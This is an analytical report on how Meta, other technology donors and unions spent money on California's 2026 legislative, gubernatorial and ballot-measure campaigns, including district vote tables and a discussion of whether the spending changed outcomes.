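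Like business groups, unions and professional associations funded committees with flattering names. The committee "South Bay Teachers and Health Care Providers Supporting Sara Deen" got 45 percent of its large contributions from the state dental association's political committee, more than twice as much as from teachers' unions. "Working People United" supported Penaloza's opponent, Jessie Lopez, but its full name at least identified its sponsor, a state council of the Service Employees International Union.

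### What the advertisements said

The advertisements that Meta helped pay for in legislative races mostly left out AI. According to Firstenberg, California Leads and Grow California relied on detailed polling and avoided mentioning the technology industry, especially AI. They promoted local politicians whom many voters already knew.

California Leads' advertisements for Gonzales used testimonials from a union electrician and other working-class residents. This was a shrewd choice because the committee's candidates often faced union-backed opponents. Grow California's advertisements for Pulido had a similar style and stressed his ties to the community.

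The candidates' own campaigns covered similar subjects. Gonzales talked about first-time home buyers, education and the cost of living. Pulido talked about education, affordable housing and public safety, and Penaloza's subjects included job training and housing for the middle class. A committee can copy a campaign's themes without contacting the campaign, by reading the candidate's website.

Firstenberg, whose group campaigns against the donors, sees this as concealment. Another possible explanation is that political advertisers generally talk about what voters care about, whatever the donor wants, and few people in Bakersfield were likely to choose an Assembly member for a position on AI audits. The advertisements that California Leads bought also had to name Meta and Google in their disclosures.

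Still, the advertisements' choice of subjects limits what an election can show about voters' views. A voter who supported Gonzales because of housing expressed no view on chatbots or data centers. If Gonzales later votes against a technology bill, he will not be breaking a promise made in the advertisements, and Meta cannot cite his victory as public support for its position. The candidate and the company both avoid a debate that might have lost them votes, since Wolffe found broad distrust of AI among voters.

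Critics of the industry wanted that debate. A screenshot on the news site San Jose Inside shows a Tech Equity Action advertisement with caricatures of Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, carved into a mock Mount Rushmore. KQED reported that the technology companies' money became a central issue in some races.

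## The other spenders and the argument over company money

Meta was one of several new sources of money in California's legislative campaigns. Grow California and California Leads, both new in 2026, spent $24 million and $17 million on these races. Together they accounted for 30 percent of independent expenditures in the races, according to *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats* (Wolffe, 2026). That share implies a final total of about $137 million in independent spending, up from $128 million on October 29.

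The two newcomers account for the increase in outside spending in 2026. Without them, the total would have been about $96 million, slightly below 2024. This comparison is rough, because other groups may have spent more in response to the newcomers. Outside spending grew at about the same rate as in the previous cycle, rising about 37 percent from 2024 to 2026 after rising roughly 35 percent from 2022 to 2024. CalMatters (2024) had already found that fall spending was increasing with each election.

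Johnson and Kimelman report that technology interests made at least 20 percent of the contributions to the outside groups and gave to five of the ten committees that spent the most. Wolffe's estimate of at least $50 million suggests that the technology share was more than a third of the spending. The two shares probably differ because committees run by unions or doctors raise money for all their political work, while Grow California and California Leads spend theirs mainly on legislative races.

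Meta's own share was smaller. If it paid for half of California Leads' budget and its own committee spent $9 million on legislative races, about the most that Wolffe's estimate allows, Meta would have supplied $17.5 million, or one dollar in eight.

Ballot measures attracted far more money than legislative races. The table shows the main committees of the technology donors and the unions. Some sums are money received and others are money spent, so the ranking is only rough. The figures for the ballot measures and for Becerra's supporters come from the FPPC's contributor lists (FPPC, 2026).

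| Committee | Main donors | Sum | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Better California | Sergey Brin, John Doerr, Eric Schmidt | $394 million given to ballot measure campaigns | Defeat the billionaire tax, make building easier |
| Yes on Prop 3 | California Teachers Association, other unions | $77 million received | Extend a tax on high incomes to fund schools and health care |
| Billionaire Tax Now | SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West | $32 million received | Pass the billionaire tax |
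| Grow California | Chris Larsen, Tim Draper | $24 million spent on legislative races | Counter organized labor |
| California Leads | Meta, Google | $17 million spent on legislative races | Elect mostly moderate Democrats |
| Meta California committee | Meta | $17 million received, after refunds | Elect candidates who support the technology industry |
| Airbnb's main committees | Airbnb | $17 million received in 2025 | Elect candidates who support tourism |
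| Working Families for Healthy Communities | Labor and community health organizations | $14 million received | Elect Becerra governor |

### What the other technology donors wanted

Larsen co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and Draper is a venture capitalist. They describe Grow California as a "counterforce" to organized labor, according to Firstenberg. Every candidate the committee opposed in the primary had union support, according to Davisite (2026), a local blog critical of the donors.

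Larsen does not share Meta's position on AI. He also paid for advertisements supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favors AI regulation and was running for Congress. Counting Grow California's $24 million as money against AI rules would therefore be a mistake. The spending may still have a similar effect in Sacramento, because unions sponsor many of the state's AI bills, and a legislator who won a seat by beating a union's candidate has less reason to vote for those bills.

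Larsen's other donations don't fit a simple anti-regulation agenda either. Two committees supporting Ben Allen, a Democrat, for insurance commissioner received $2.6 million in large contributions, $2.1 million of it from Larsen. An environmental group sponsored one of the committees, and the California Business Roundtable sponsored the other.

Airbnb's interest is mostly in short-term rentals, which cities can restrict. It gave its main committees $17 million in 2025, more than eight times its total for the previous election cycle, according to Politico's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’*. The company said it would support state and local candidates who would boost tourism.

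Uber's concerns go back to a fight over whether its drivers are employees. In 2020 Uber and similar companies spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure to settle the question in their favor, and Uber has since spent millions to elect sympathetic Democrats to the Legislature. In the 2026 cycle it put $12 million into a proposed measure to limit what lawyers can take from car accident settlements. That measure did not reach the November ballot.

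The richest people in technology put money into the fight over Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, which proposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on net worth above $1 billion, including gains on unsold shares. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had given nothing to a California ballot measure campaign since 2008. He put an initial $20 million into Building a Better California, and his contributions in the state had reached $85 million by July, as Hase reported.

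Building a Better California gave $158.5 million to the main committee against the Proposition 40 tax and another $218 million to campaigns for two measures that the tax's sponsors opposed. The committee calls itself a campaign of "Doctors, Teachers, Small Businesses, Working Families and Public Safety." Building a Better California supplied 99.8 percent of the committee's large contributions.

These sums are far larger than anything Meta spent on California's elections, but they came from individuals protecting their own wealth. Brin spent his own money, separately from the company money Google gave to California Leads. Counting both as "Big Tech" spending makes the campaign against AI regulation look several times larger than it was.

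Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is among the leading donors to Building a Better California, which gave $10 million to support Proposition 45, a measure to change environmental review. His wife, Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to oppose it.

### The national groups that fight over AI

Leading the Future is a national network of super PACs that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Ron Conway. In 2025, the network announced plans for a California super PAC. In February 2026, one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, told Politico that it had no details to share yet but "everything is on the table."

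There is little sign that this led to anything in state races. Leading the Future is not among the top contributors to the committees on the FPPC's lists, and Johnson and Kimelman don't name it among the largest donors in legislative races. The network may have seen no need for a second committee, since Meta, Google and Conway's firm were already funding California Leads.

Public First Action, a national group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation, is also missing from the FPPC's lists. Either group could have spent smaller sums that don't appear on the lists, but neither was a major force in the state's 2026 races.

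Other supporters of regulation spent little on candidates. A committee sponsored by Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, gave one candidate $39,200, according to CalMatters (2026). That is the legal maximum for a candidate for governor. But FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot* records $10 million in support of a chatbot safety measure. OpenAI had pledged the same amount to its own coalition on the subject, so the money was probably OpenAI's, which would make the company the biggest spender on an AI safety proposal in California.

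### Labor and its allies

No official total exists for labor's political spending, but the FPPC's lists give a minimum. Unions supplied about $135 million of the large contributions to ballot measure campaigns. The main items were:

- **School and health funding:** $76.7 million for Proposition 3, including $60.5 million from the California Teachers Association.
- **The billionaire tax:** $31.8 million from SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a health care union, which also covered its campaign against the two competing measures.
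- **Environmental review:** $9.6 million, mainly from construction unions, against Proposition 45.

The remaining $17 million or so went to campaigns on housing, voter identification and local taxes, and to a smaller campaign against the two measures that competed with the billionaire tax.

Unions spent less visibly on legislative races. They gave about $4.5 million to four large committees in Senate District 24 and Assembly Districts 66 and 68. Nearly half went to one committee supporting Assembly candidate Jessie Lopez. A committee for Jackie Elward, another labor-backed candidate, raised $1.6 million.

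Labor's real total for legislative races must be higher, because unions also spend through committees that work in many races. Transparency USA, a website that compiles campaign finance data, shows $5.2 million for a domestic workers' committee and $4.8 million for a carpenters' union committee. Some of that money may have gone to other contests.

Becerra was not labor's only choice in the governor's race. The state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) had earlier sponsored a $5 million committee for Eric Swalwell, who did not reach the November ballot.

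Trial lawyers are frequent allies of labor, partly because both want workers and consumers to be able to sue companies. The Consumer Attorneys of California's political committee gave $450,000 to support John Erickson in Senate District 24, more than any union gave. Supporters also put $43.7 million behind two proposed ballot measures, one on rideshare companies' accountability and one on the right to choose one's lawyer. Much of that money probably came from trial lawyers, because Uber's own proposed measure would have cut their fees. None of the three measures qualified for the November ballot.

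Smart Justice California, which works on criminal justice reform, gave $725,000 to four committees on the same side as unions. One of its two largest donors is Patty Quillin, who is married to Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, so progressive candidates also received some technology money.

Unions also contribute volunteers, whose work campaign reports don't measure well. KQED's *In This North Bay Assembly Race, Big Tech and Labor Battle* (2026) describes dozens of volunteers gathered in a park in October to knock on doors for Elward. Most were union members, including sheet metal workers and school support staff. California Leads can pay for mailers and television time, but it has no members to send door to door.

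Unions would have faced wealthy opponents even without Meta and Larsen, because other business groups also fought labor. The Chamber of Commerce's JOBSPAC spent $1.8 million opposing Erickson, slightly more than the listed committee supporting him raised.

### The case against the companies

Catherine Bracy founded TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation. She told CalMatters (2026) that technology companies had to spend so much because they were "on the wrong side of history" and unpopular. TechEquity spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy in 2025, while the large technology companies spent $39 million on state politics. Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, also criticized the spending as an attempt to buy influence, according to Route Fifty (2026).

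Crystal Zermeño, a coordinator for the advocacy group California Common Good, argues in CalMatters' *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026) that the donors want a "handpicked" Legislature. Her main example is Assembly District 67, where about 98 percent of roughly $10 million in outside spending favored Mark Pulido.

Her example is strong evidence that a few donors can dominate a race, but not that they can dominate the Legislature. At $10 million each, contests in all 80 Assembly districts would cost $800 million, about six times what all outside groups spent on both houses in 2026. But companies need only enough sympathetic Democrats to block a bill, and $50 million is enough to matter if they concentrate it on the few safe districts with an open seat.

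Donors usually look for candidates who already agree with them, and those candidates may vote the same way with or without the money, so "buying" is also too simple a description. The public still has a reason to care, because the spending can determine which views reach the Capitol even if it doesn't change anyone's mind.

Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, raises a different objection in *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*. It argues that the cryptocurrency industry's $260 million campaign in 2024 avoided the word "crypto" in its advertisements because the industry's agenda was unpopular, and that AI companies hoped to do the same. California Leads' advertisements also mostly left out AI.

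The critics' argument is strongest for elections to the Legislature. When realtors' groups gave $20 million to support a home construction measure in 2026, voters could read the measure and reject it. A company that helps elect a legislator gets someone who will vote on hundreds of bills over two or four years, and the campaign may have been about housing or public safety rather than technology. Unions use the same kind of advertising, so the criticism applies to them too, though voters can more easily guess what a teachers' union wants than what California Leads wants.

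### Self-defense and the power of unions

The companies reply that they are protecting themselves, as any interest group would. Robert Singleton leads California policy for the Chamber of Progress, an association funded by technology companies. He told Politico that the companies had returned to state politics because of a "mountain of legislation," Newsom's departure and the lack of action in Congress.

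The comparison with other interest groups is fair when it comes to methods. Oil and real estate companies have long funded committees to shape the Legislature, while technology companies mostly stayed out. Andrew Acosta, a Democratic consultant, said Silicon Valley had "zero interest in Sacramento" until a bill affected it. The sums are not unusual either. The realtors' groups gave $20 million, the same amount Meta put into its California committee in total, and the teachers' association spent three times that on one ballot measure.

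But an industry's right to defend itself doesn't ensure that anyone can afford to answer it, and the spending is much less balanced on AI safety than on labor issues. Unions can spend millions of dollars against the companies over jobs and workplace surveillance. The supporters of regulation on outside audits or catastrophic risks from frontier models are mostly small nonprofits like TechEquity and Encode. They can still win in the Legislature, but they can't finance an Assembly campaign that a large company opposes.

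The source of the money also differs. The California Teachers Association has more than 300,000 members and is funded by their dues, according to CalMatters' *Two huge California unions clash over money, political clout this election season* (2026). Its $60.5 million for Proposition 3 is about $200 per member. Since 2018, public employees have not had to pay a union to keep their jobs. A teacher who dislikes the union's politics can leave the union and keep the money, while a Meta shareholder who dislikes Zuckerberg's decision has to accept it or sell the shares. The difference is one of degree, because unions still don't ask each member before they support a candidate.

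Larsen defends his own spending on different grounds, telling Politico that "the unions control Sacramento" and that business is powerful elsewhere but not in California. *Tech Bet Big on California* (Smith, 2026) also describes him and Brin as open about wanting to reduce labor's influence.

Labor is one of the strongest forces in the state's politics, but it does not control Sacramento. Newsom signed most of the AI bills on the unions' main list in 2026, but there were far fewer of those bills than the unions had promised. In earlier years, he vetoed union bills on self-driving trucks and automated firing.

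Business also had plenty of money to compete with. In the ballot measure campaigns, Building a Better California alone gave almost three times as much as the unions' $135 million. Labor had an advantage in legislative races partly because technology donors had rarely taken part in them. Grow California and California Leads had largely closed that gap within a year, which supports Larsen's case for a counterweight but undercuts his claim that unions were in control.

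Unions are also less united than Larsen's remark suggests. Carpenters' committees joined Brin's group in funding the campaign for the home construction measure, as they had for Proposition 1. Even the California Policy Center, which is hostile to most unions, praises the carpenters for supporting new housing. A committee of the state's prison guards spent $50,000 to support Republican Assemblymember Greg Wallis, according to CalMatters. Uber and California Leads also supported him.

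## The candidates and their races

In 2026, outside groups concentrated on competitive legislative races between a Democrat and a Republican, and on races in safely Democratic districts between two Democrats with different politics, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026). California Leads, the committee that Meta and Google fund, took part in both kinds of race. Several of the Democrats it supported won, but at least three of the Republicans lost.

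The table lists eight candidates helped by California Leads or Meta's own committee. The Meta column includes Google's share of California Leads, and the Larsen column includes Tim Draper's share of Grow California. A dash marks anything not confirmed.

| Candidate | Seat | Main rivals | Meta's committees | Larsen's Grow California | June primary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Pulido (D) | Assembly District 67 | Ada Briceño | More than $1.25 million | More than $2.4 million, mostly against Briceño | 25.9%, advanced | Won |
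| David Penaloza (D) | Assembly District 68 | Jessie Lopez | More than $820,000 | More than $1.1 million against Lopez, plus ads for Penaloza | 32.6%, advanced | — |
| Andrae Gonzales (D) | Assembly seat in Bakersfield | — | More than $1.66 million | — | Among Firstenberg's winners | — |
| Annalisa Perea (D) | Assembly seat in Fresno | — | Supported, sum unknown | — | Advanced | Won |
| Scott Sakakihara (D) | Senate District 10 | Anne Kepner, David Cohen, Linda Price | Supported, sum unknown | — | 28% in an early count, advanced | Won |
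| Greg Wallis (R) | Assembly District 47 | Leila Namvar | Supported, sum unknown | — | 48% in an early count | Lost |
| Tony Strickland (R) | State Senate, sitting member | — | Supported, sum unknown | — | — | Lost |
| Ed Musgrove (R) | Senate seat in San Diego | — | Supported, sum unknown | — | — | Lost |

The district percentages for the June primary come from counts in the first week after the vote and may differ slightly from the final results, which the California Secretary of State (2026) certified on July 10. The November outcomes come from news reports, pending certified results due by December 11 (California Secretary of State, *Election Results*, 2026).

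Wolffe's CalMatters story says "at least nine" Democrats won with technology money. Its summary first said ten, but CalMatters updated the page on November 10 and the summary now gives the lower number too. That total includes Democrats who had help from Larsen or other companies, so it doesn't show how many won with Meta's support. Only Pulido, Perea and Sakakihara are confirmed as winners backed by Meta money.

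California Leads spent $8.8 million from January to June, about half of its total for the year, according to *Thank U, next*, a hostile account in the trial lawyers' publication Advocate Magazine. Grow California had spent $15.9 million by then, or two-thirds of its total. In June, eleven of the twelve candidates the two committees supported advanced to the November ballot, by Firstenberg's count.

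### Assembly District 67: Pulido and Briceño

Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, began the spring as the favorite among the Democrats. The state party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had endorsed her. Wolffe reports that her campaign's polling put her well ahead of Mark Pulido, a councilmember in Cerritos.

Interest groups then spent $9.2 million against Briceño and for Pulido in less than eight weeks. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000. Two cardrooms, which are local gambling businesses, spent $500,000 to support Briceño.

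Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido "made it past the primary because of the $10 million." Her figure is about right if it includes Pulido's own campaign spending, although some of the money promoted him rather than attacking her.

Larsen's role is easier to trace than Meta's. Grow California spent more than $1.4 million on ads against Briceño and, in mid-May, more than $1 million on digital ads for Pulido, according to Firstenberg.

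Sources disagree about how much California Leads spent to support Pulido. Firstenberg puts the figure at more than $1.25 million, while Time (2026) reported three days after the primary that it was almost a quarter of a million dollars. The higher figure is more likely to be correct because it is more specific and came later, and because Time also gives a low figure for Grow California's support: "hundreds of thousands of dollars," when the digital advertisements alone cost over a million. Time may have counted only some of the payments.

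Even by the higher figure, Meta's share of the total was modest. If Meta supplied half of California Leads' money, as it did at the start, it accounted for about $625,000 of the $1.25 million, or 7 percent of the $9.2 million total. Meta's own committee may have added to that.

By June 9, Pulido had 22,619 votes and Briceño 20,327, according to the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 67* (2026). In percentages, that was 25.9 to 23.3. The result looked very different in the two counties that share the district:

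| Part of the district | Pulido | Briceño | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | 6,967 | 3,321 | Pulido by 3,646 |
| Orange County | 15,652 | 17,006 | Briceño by 1,354 |
| Whole district | 22,619 | 20,327 | Pulido by 2,292 |

Pulido owed his lead to the smaller Los Angeles County part of the district, which includes Cerritos, where he holds office. Briceño beat him in Orange County, where about four-fifths of the district's voters live, despite the advertising against her. Local reputation clearly helped Pulido, but the advertisements may also have reduced Briceño's lead in Orange County.

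Election officials had counted roughly 87,000 votes in the district by June 9, so the outside groups had spent about $105 for each of those votes. Pulido won the seat in November.

The two candidates did not really argue about technology. Firstenberg reports that Briceño called for regulating AI. Pulido campaigned on other subjects, and his campaign did not answer Wolffe's requests for comment after the election.

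### Assembly District 68: Penaloza and Lopez

The neighboring contest in Santa Ana was between two members of the city council. David Penaloza was mayor pro tem, who stands in for the mayor, and Jessie Lopez was also a labor organizer. Like Briceño, Lopez ran on regulating AI, while Penaloza talked about affordability.

Firstenberg writes that Lopez "lost by less than 1,000 votes." She did finish behind Penaloza, but under the top-two primary second place was enough. The California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 68* (2026) gives the count on June 9:

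| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Penaloza | Democrat | 22,448 | 32.6% |
| Jessie Lopez | Democrat | 21,355 | 31.0% |
| Mayra Ruiz | Republican | 20,399 | 29.7% |
| Shannon Wingfield | Democrat | 4,583 | 6.7% |

Lopez trailed Penaloza by 1,093 votes and led Ruiz by 956. The FPPC (2026) lists committees for both Lopez and Penaloza among those formed for the general election, so Lopez will be on the November ballot.

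Lopez finished narrowly ahead of Ruiz, a Republican, for second place. Grow California spent more than $1.1 million on advertisements against her. If about a thousand more of her voters had stayed home, Penaloza would have faced Ruiz instead, and would almost certainly have won, because Democrats received 70 percent of the district's June vote.

Penaloza had to fight a second campaign against Lopez, a well-funded Democrat. The Service Employees International Union's committees gave $1.65 million to the main group supporting Lopez, about two-thirds of the $2.46 million that group raised from its largest contributors. Groups representing nurses, school employees and environmental voters gave much of the rest.

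Penaloza's side still had more. California Leads' $820,000, Grow California's advertisements and money from the employers' committee "Focused on Affordability," to which California Leads also contributed, total more than $3 million. These figures cover different periods, but they suggest an advantage of less than 1.5 to 1. In District 67, outside groups had spent about 18 times as much for Pulido as for Briceño.

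With Ruiz out, the 20,399 people who had voted for her could decide the November race if they voted for either Democrat. That suited the business groups trying to elect the more moderate one because, whatever Lopez said about AI, Republicans in Santa Ana had little reason to vote for a union-backed labor organizer.

### Senate District 10: Sakakihara

Scott Sakakihara's race had the most direct connection to Silicon Valley. Senate District 10 covers parts of Alameda and Santa Clara counties. His rivals included Anne Kepner, a lawyer and consumer advocate, and David Cohen, a member of the San Jose City Council. Neither advanced past the primary.

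Technology committees and investors spent $3.41 million supporting Sakakihara in that round, according to figures San Jose Inside took from The Truth About Tech Money, a website critical of the donors. Meta and Uber were among his supporters, but the total doesn't show how much each company spent.

An early count in ABC7 News' *Election Results* (2026) had Sakakihara first with 28 percent and Linda Price, a Republican, second with 26. If that order held, he got a Republican opponent in November, as Penaloza nearly had. A Republican has little chance in this part of the Bay Area, so the June contest among the Democrats, which Sakakihara won, largely settled who would hold the seat.

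Firstenberg describes the successful candidates backed by California Leads and Grow California as local politicians with no connection to the technology industry. This description fits the public careers of Pulido, Penaloza and Gonzales, but not that of Sakakihara, a former Palantir executive.

### Bakersfield and Fresno

California Leads' largest known investment was more than $1.66 million in support of Andrae Gonzales, a councilmember in Bakersfield, outside both the Bay Area and Los Angeles. That is a third more than it spent supporting Pulido, and equal to nearly a fifth of all its spending through June.

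There is no record of a comparable sum from Larsen for Gonzales, so the Gonzales race is a better example of what Meta and Google's committee did by itself. Like Pulido, Gonzales campaigned on subjects other than technology.

Annalisa Perea, a member of the Fresno City Council, ran for an open Assembly seat. *Democrats Annalisa Perea and Deborah Klein Lopez Frontrunners* (criticalreport, 2026) described her as a favorite after the primary. By November 10 she was an assemblymember-elect, according to a caption in Wolffe's story.

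Perea's race shows why it is hard to judge a committee's influence by whether its candidates win. If she was already the front-runner in June, Meta's later support may have done more to gain goodwill with a likely legislator than to affect the race.

### Assembly District 12, where the money lost

Jackie Elward, the Rohnert Park councilmember backed by organized labor, won despite nearly $4 million in spending for her opponent, a Marin County supervisor.

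That money probably had nothing to do with Meta. KQED says it came from a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires. Larsen and Draper's Grow California fits that description. California Leads and the Meta California committee do not, because companies supply nearly all of their money. The defeat should therefore count against Grow California, not Meta's committee.

Elward made the spending part of her campaign. While knocking on doors in Petaluma, she told KQED that billionaires should have "no part in influencing this race." A postal carrier there told her he was proud to vote for her because she had come to his union's rally and one of its meetings. Her message was more about who should have a say in the district than about any particular rule for AI.

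She also had more help than Briceño. The largest committee supporting her raised almost $1.6 million, and the billionaires' committee spent about two and a half times that. Voters in District 12 were therefore much more likely to see both sides' advertisements than voters in District 67 had been in the spring.

Some equally expensive contests had little to do with technology companies. In Senate District 24, in Los Angeles County, the FPPC's lists show about $7.9 million in large contributions connected to Brian Goldsmith and John Erickson, counting committees for and against each of them. Russell and Karen Mack Goldsmith gave $2 million, or 60 percent of the large contributions to the committee supporting Brian Goldsmith. The rest of the money in the race came mainly from other wealthy individuals, unions, trial lawyers and the Chamber of Commerce. Meta, Google and Larsen are not listed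 as direct contributors.

### The Republicans California Leads supported

California Leads had less success in competitive districts. Senator Tony Strickland and Assemblymember Greg Wallis lost their seats, and Ed Musgrove lost a Senate race in San Diego. Nathan Click, the committee's strategist, celebrated the winners but would not comment on these defeats, according to Wolffe.

KESQ's *Election Results* (2026) showed Wallis first with 48 percent on the morning after the June primary, ahead of Leila Namvar with 30 and Jason Byors with 22. With less than half the vote, the incumbent had reason to worry. He had to win over some of his opponents' voters in a year when Democrats gained across the country.

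Here the Democrats' national gains probably mattered more than anything a committee could buy.

### The governor's race

In February, Meta left open whether it would take part in the race for governor. Much of Silicon Valley was already backing Matt Mahan, the Democratic mayor of San Jose. The committee California Back to Basics had raised $3.27 million for him by February 12, including $1 million from the investor Michael Seibel, according to the FPPC's *June 2026 Primary Election* (2026). Meta was not among the committee's eight leading donors.

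Mahan and Zuckerberg were classmates at Harvard, and Mahan has said that Zuckerberg talked him into a technology career instead of law school, Fortune (2026) reports. By early May, committees supporting Mahan had raised more than $25 million from donors including Google co-founder Sergey Brin, venture capitalist Michael Moritz and Reddit chief executive Steve Huffman.

The donors' reasons for liking Mahan are partly disputed. CalMatters argued that his promise of efficient government and his opposition to new taxes would protect them from the Legislature's plans to regulate technology and tax the rich. Mahan told the Miami Herald that he had "spoken very little about tech" with any donor and that the conversations were about housing and schools. Both accounts may be true, since a donor who already likes a candidate's general approach does not need to ask about a particular AI bill.

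Mahan finished sixth in the June primary with just under 4 percent of the vote, although his campaign had raised more than $13 million and independent committees had added more than $21 million, by Firstenberg's figures. ABC7 News' *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election* gives a similar total of more than $33 million and attributes it to Silicon Valley donors and committees. That is a little too narrow, because his supporters also included Rick Caruso, a Los Angeles developer.

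Firstenberg argues that technology money has more effect in local races, and the spending per voter supports this. About 9.4 million Californians voted in the primary, so the $34 million for Mahan came to roughly $3.60 per voter. In Assembly District 67, the $9.2 million came to nearly 30 times as much per voter. Mahan also had to compete for news coverage with several better-known candidates for governor, while most people in an Assembly district hear very little about the race except from advertisements.

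Ethan Agarwal, a technology founder, also lost a smaller campaign for Congress. He ran against Representative Ro Khanna in Silicon Valley with support from some of the same circles and finished fourth, behind two Republicans. Unlike the committees' candidates for the Legislature, Agarwal openly presented himself as a technology entrepreneur.

Meta backed Xavier Becerra for governor. In late May, it gave $245,000 to a committee supporting him, a week after Uber gave the same group $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race*. Mahan's campaign was fading by then. If this contribution is part of the roughly $1.2 million that Meta's committee spent supporting Becerra, about four-fifths of that total came at other times, presumably after he reached the final round.

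As state attorney general in 2019, Becerra went to court to make Facebook hand over documents for an investigation into its privacy practices. Meta may have expected little from him on policy and simply wanted to be on good terms with the likely next governor.

Other donors moved to Becerra once Mahan was out of the race. Lisa Pritzker gave Becerra the maximum of $39,200 on June 15, after her former husband, the investor John Pritzker, put $500,000 into a committee for Mahan. Instacart's parent company also gave Becerra the maximum after contributing $25,000 to Mahan's side. A veteran of three Democratic presidential campaigns told Mission Local (2026) that such donors "don't want to be shut out of the Becerra administration." This explanation fits Meta less well, because its first known contribution came before the primary.

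Becerra finished first in June, 312,245 votes ahead of the Republican Steve Hilton, according to the June 16 count in *California Election Results 2026* (2026). Outside money heavily favored him in the general election. Besides the $14 million from labor and health groups for Becerra, a separate committee raised $2.5 million to oppose Hilton, according to the FPPC's lists. Its donors were the businessman Bill Bloomfield, a group sponsored by the Democratic Governors Association, the nurses' union and the Service Employees International Union. No committee that was formed to support Hilton or oppose Becerra reached the $1 million needed to appear on those lists.

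Technology donors Brin and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, supported both Hilton and Mahan before the primary, Fortune reports. Becerra and Hilton faced each other in the November 3 election, and the state is due to publish the certified count by December 11.

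## Did the spending change results or policy?

Most of the legislative candidates backed by technology money won in 2026. By Firstenberg's count, eleven of the twelve candidates whom California Leads or Grow California supported advanced from the June primary, and according to Wolffe, almost all of the new committees' favorites won in November. The record looks less impressive with the losses included. At least nine of the Democrats won, but three Republicans lost, as did the Marin County supervisor who ran against Jackie Elward.

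### Why the win rate proves little

Some candidates can get through a top-two primary easily. Greg Wallis, a sitting Assembly member, was never likely to be eliminated in June, because he had only two opponents and two of the three candidates advanced.

The committees also had good reason to back likely winners, because a friendly legislator can be useful to a company for years. A committee that picks candidates this way can win most of its races without changing any of the results. Both committees used detailed polling and preferred local politicians whom voters already knew. Annalisa Perea, for example, was a favorite in Fresno before the fall campaign began. National AI committees do much the same. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the industry-funded Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that they usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly beat newcomers.

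Party affiliation explains many of the other results. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Can California Republicans turn their “dumpster fire” around?* that Republicans lost a third of their seats in the Legislature. California Leads would have had to overcome a national trend to save Wallis and Tony Strickland, and it couldn't. In safe Democratic districts, a Democrat was going to win in November whatever Meta did. Where the November opponent was a Republican, as seems to have been the case for Scott Sakakihara, any effect of the money would have come in the primary.

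### The best case for an effect

Campaign spending is most likely to change the result of a primary when several little-known candidates from the same party compete. Voters can't use party labels to choose among them, news coverage is thin, and a small shift in votes can decide who reaches the general election.

Assembly District 67 met all of these conditions. Morales, who was not a Democrat, apparently finished first in June, according to the La Mirada Lamplighter (2026), so Democrats Mark Pulido and Ada Briceño were competing for second place. The Democrats together took about 62 percent of the vote, so whichever of the two advanced would be the favorite in November.

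Pulido led Briceño by 2,292 votes in the California Secretary of State's count of June 9. Outside groups had spent $9.2 million on his side:

| $9.2 million divided by | Number | Dollars each |
|---|---|---|
| Registered voters in the district | 264,876 | $35 |
| Votes for Pulido | 22,619 | $407 |
| Votes in Pulido's lead over Briceño | 2,292 | $4,014 |

These averages don't show how many people changed their minds, but the advertising could have decided who took the seat by changing a small number of votes. Briceño would have finished ahead of Pulido if 1,147 of his voters, or 1.3 percent of the roughly 87,000 people who voted, had chosen her instead.

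Matt Mahan had a much harder task in his campaign for governor. He won 327,477 votes in the California Secretary of State's certified count, almost two million fewer than Steve Hilton, who finished second. Mahan's side had more than three times as much money as Pulido's, but advertising could not plausibly have closed a gap that large.

Briceño's own polling had put her well ahead before the advertising began, and almost nobody paid to respond to the ads. Both facts suggest that the money mattered in District 67. The polling is weaker evidence than it seems, because campaigns tend to publicize flattering polls and many voters have not chosen an Assembly candidate two months before a primary.

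Pulido's local reputation is the main alternative explanation for his lead, because the whole lead came from the part of the district around his home city. The race was so close that he may have needed both that reputation and the advertising.

The race is weaker evidence of Meta's influence than of the influence of technology money as a whole. California Leads accounted for about $1.25 million of the $9.2 million on Pulido's side. Without it, that side would still have had almost $8 million, against $500,000 in outside money for Briceño. The last million dollars probably had less effect than the first, because by then many voters had seen the message repeatedly. A convincing answer would require polls from before and after the advertising.

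### What research on campaign spending has found

Political scientists have long struggled to measure the effect of campaign money because donors give to likely winners, so money and victory go together even where the money has no effect. The better studies avoid this problem by using experiments or sudden changes in the law.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign randomly picks which voters to contact by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choices with those of the other voters. The average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Some campaigns persuaded voters months ahead, but the effect faded before election day.

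The likely reason is that most voters already learn what they want to know from a party label. The finding fits the defeats of Wallis and Strickland in November. It applies poorly to the June race in District 67, because experiments did find persuasion in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to go by. But there are fewer of those experiments, and most tested a single form of contact rather than $9 million of advertising.

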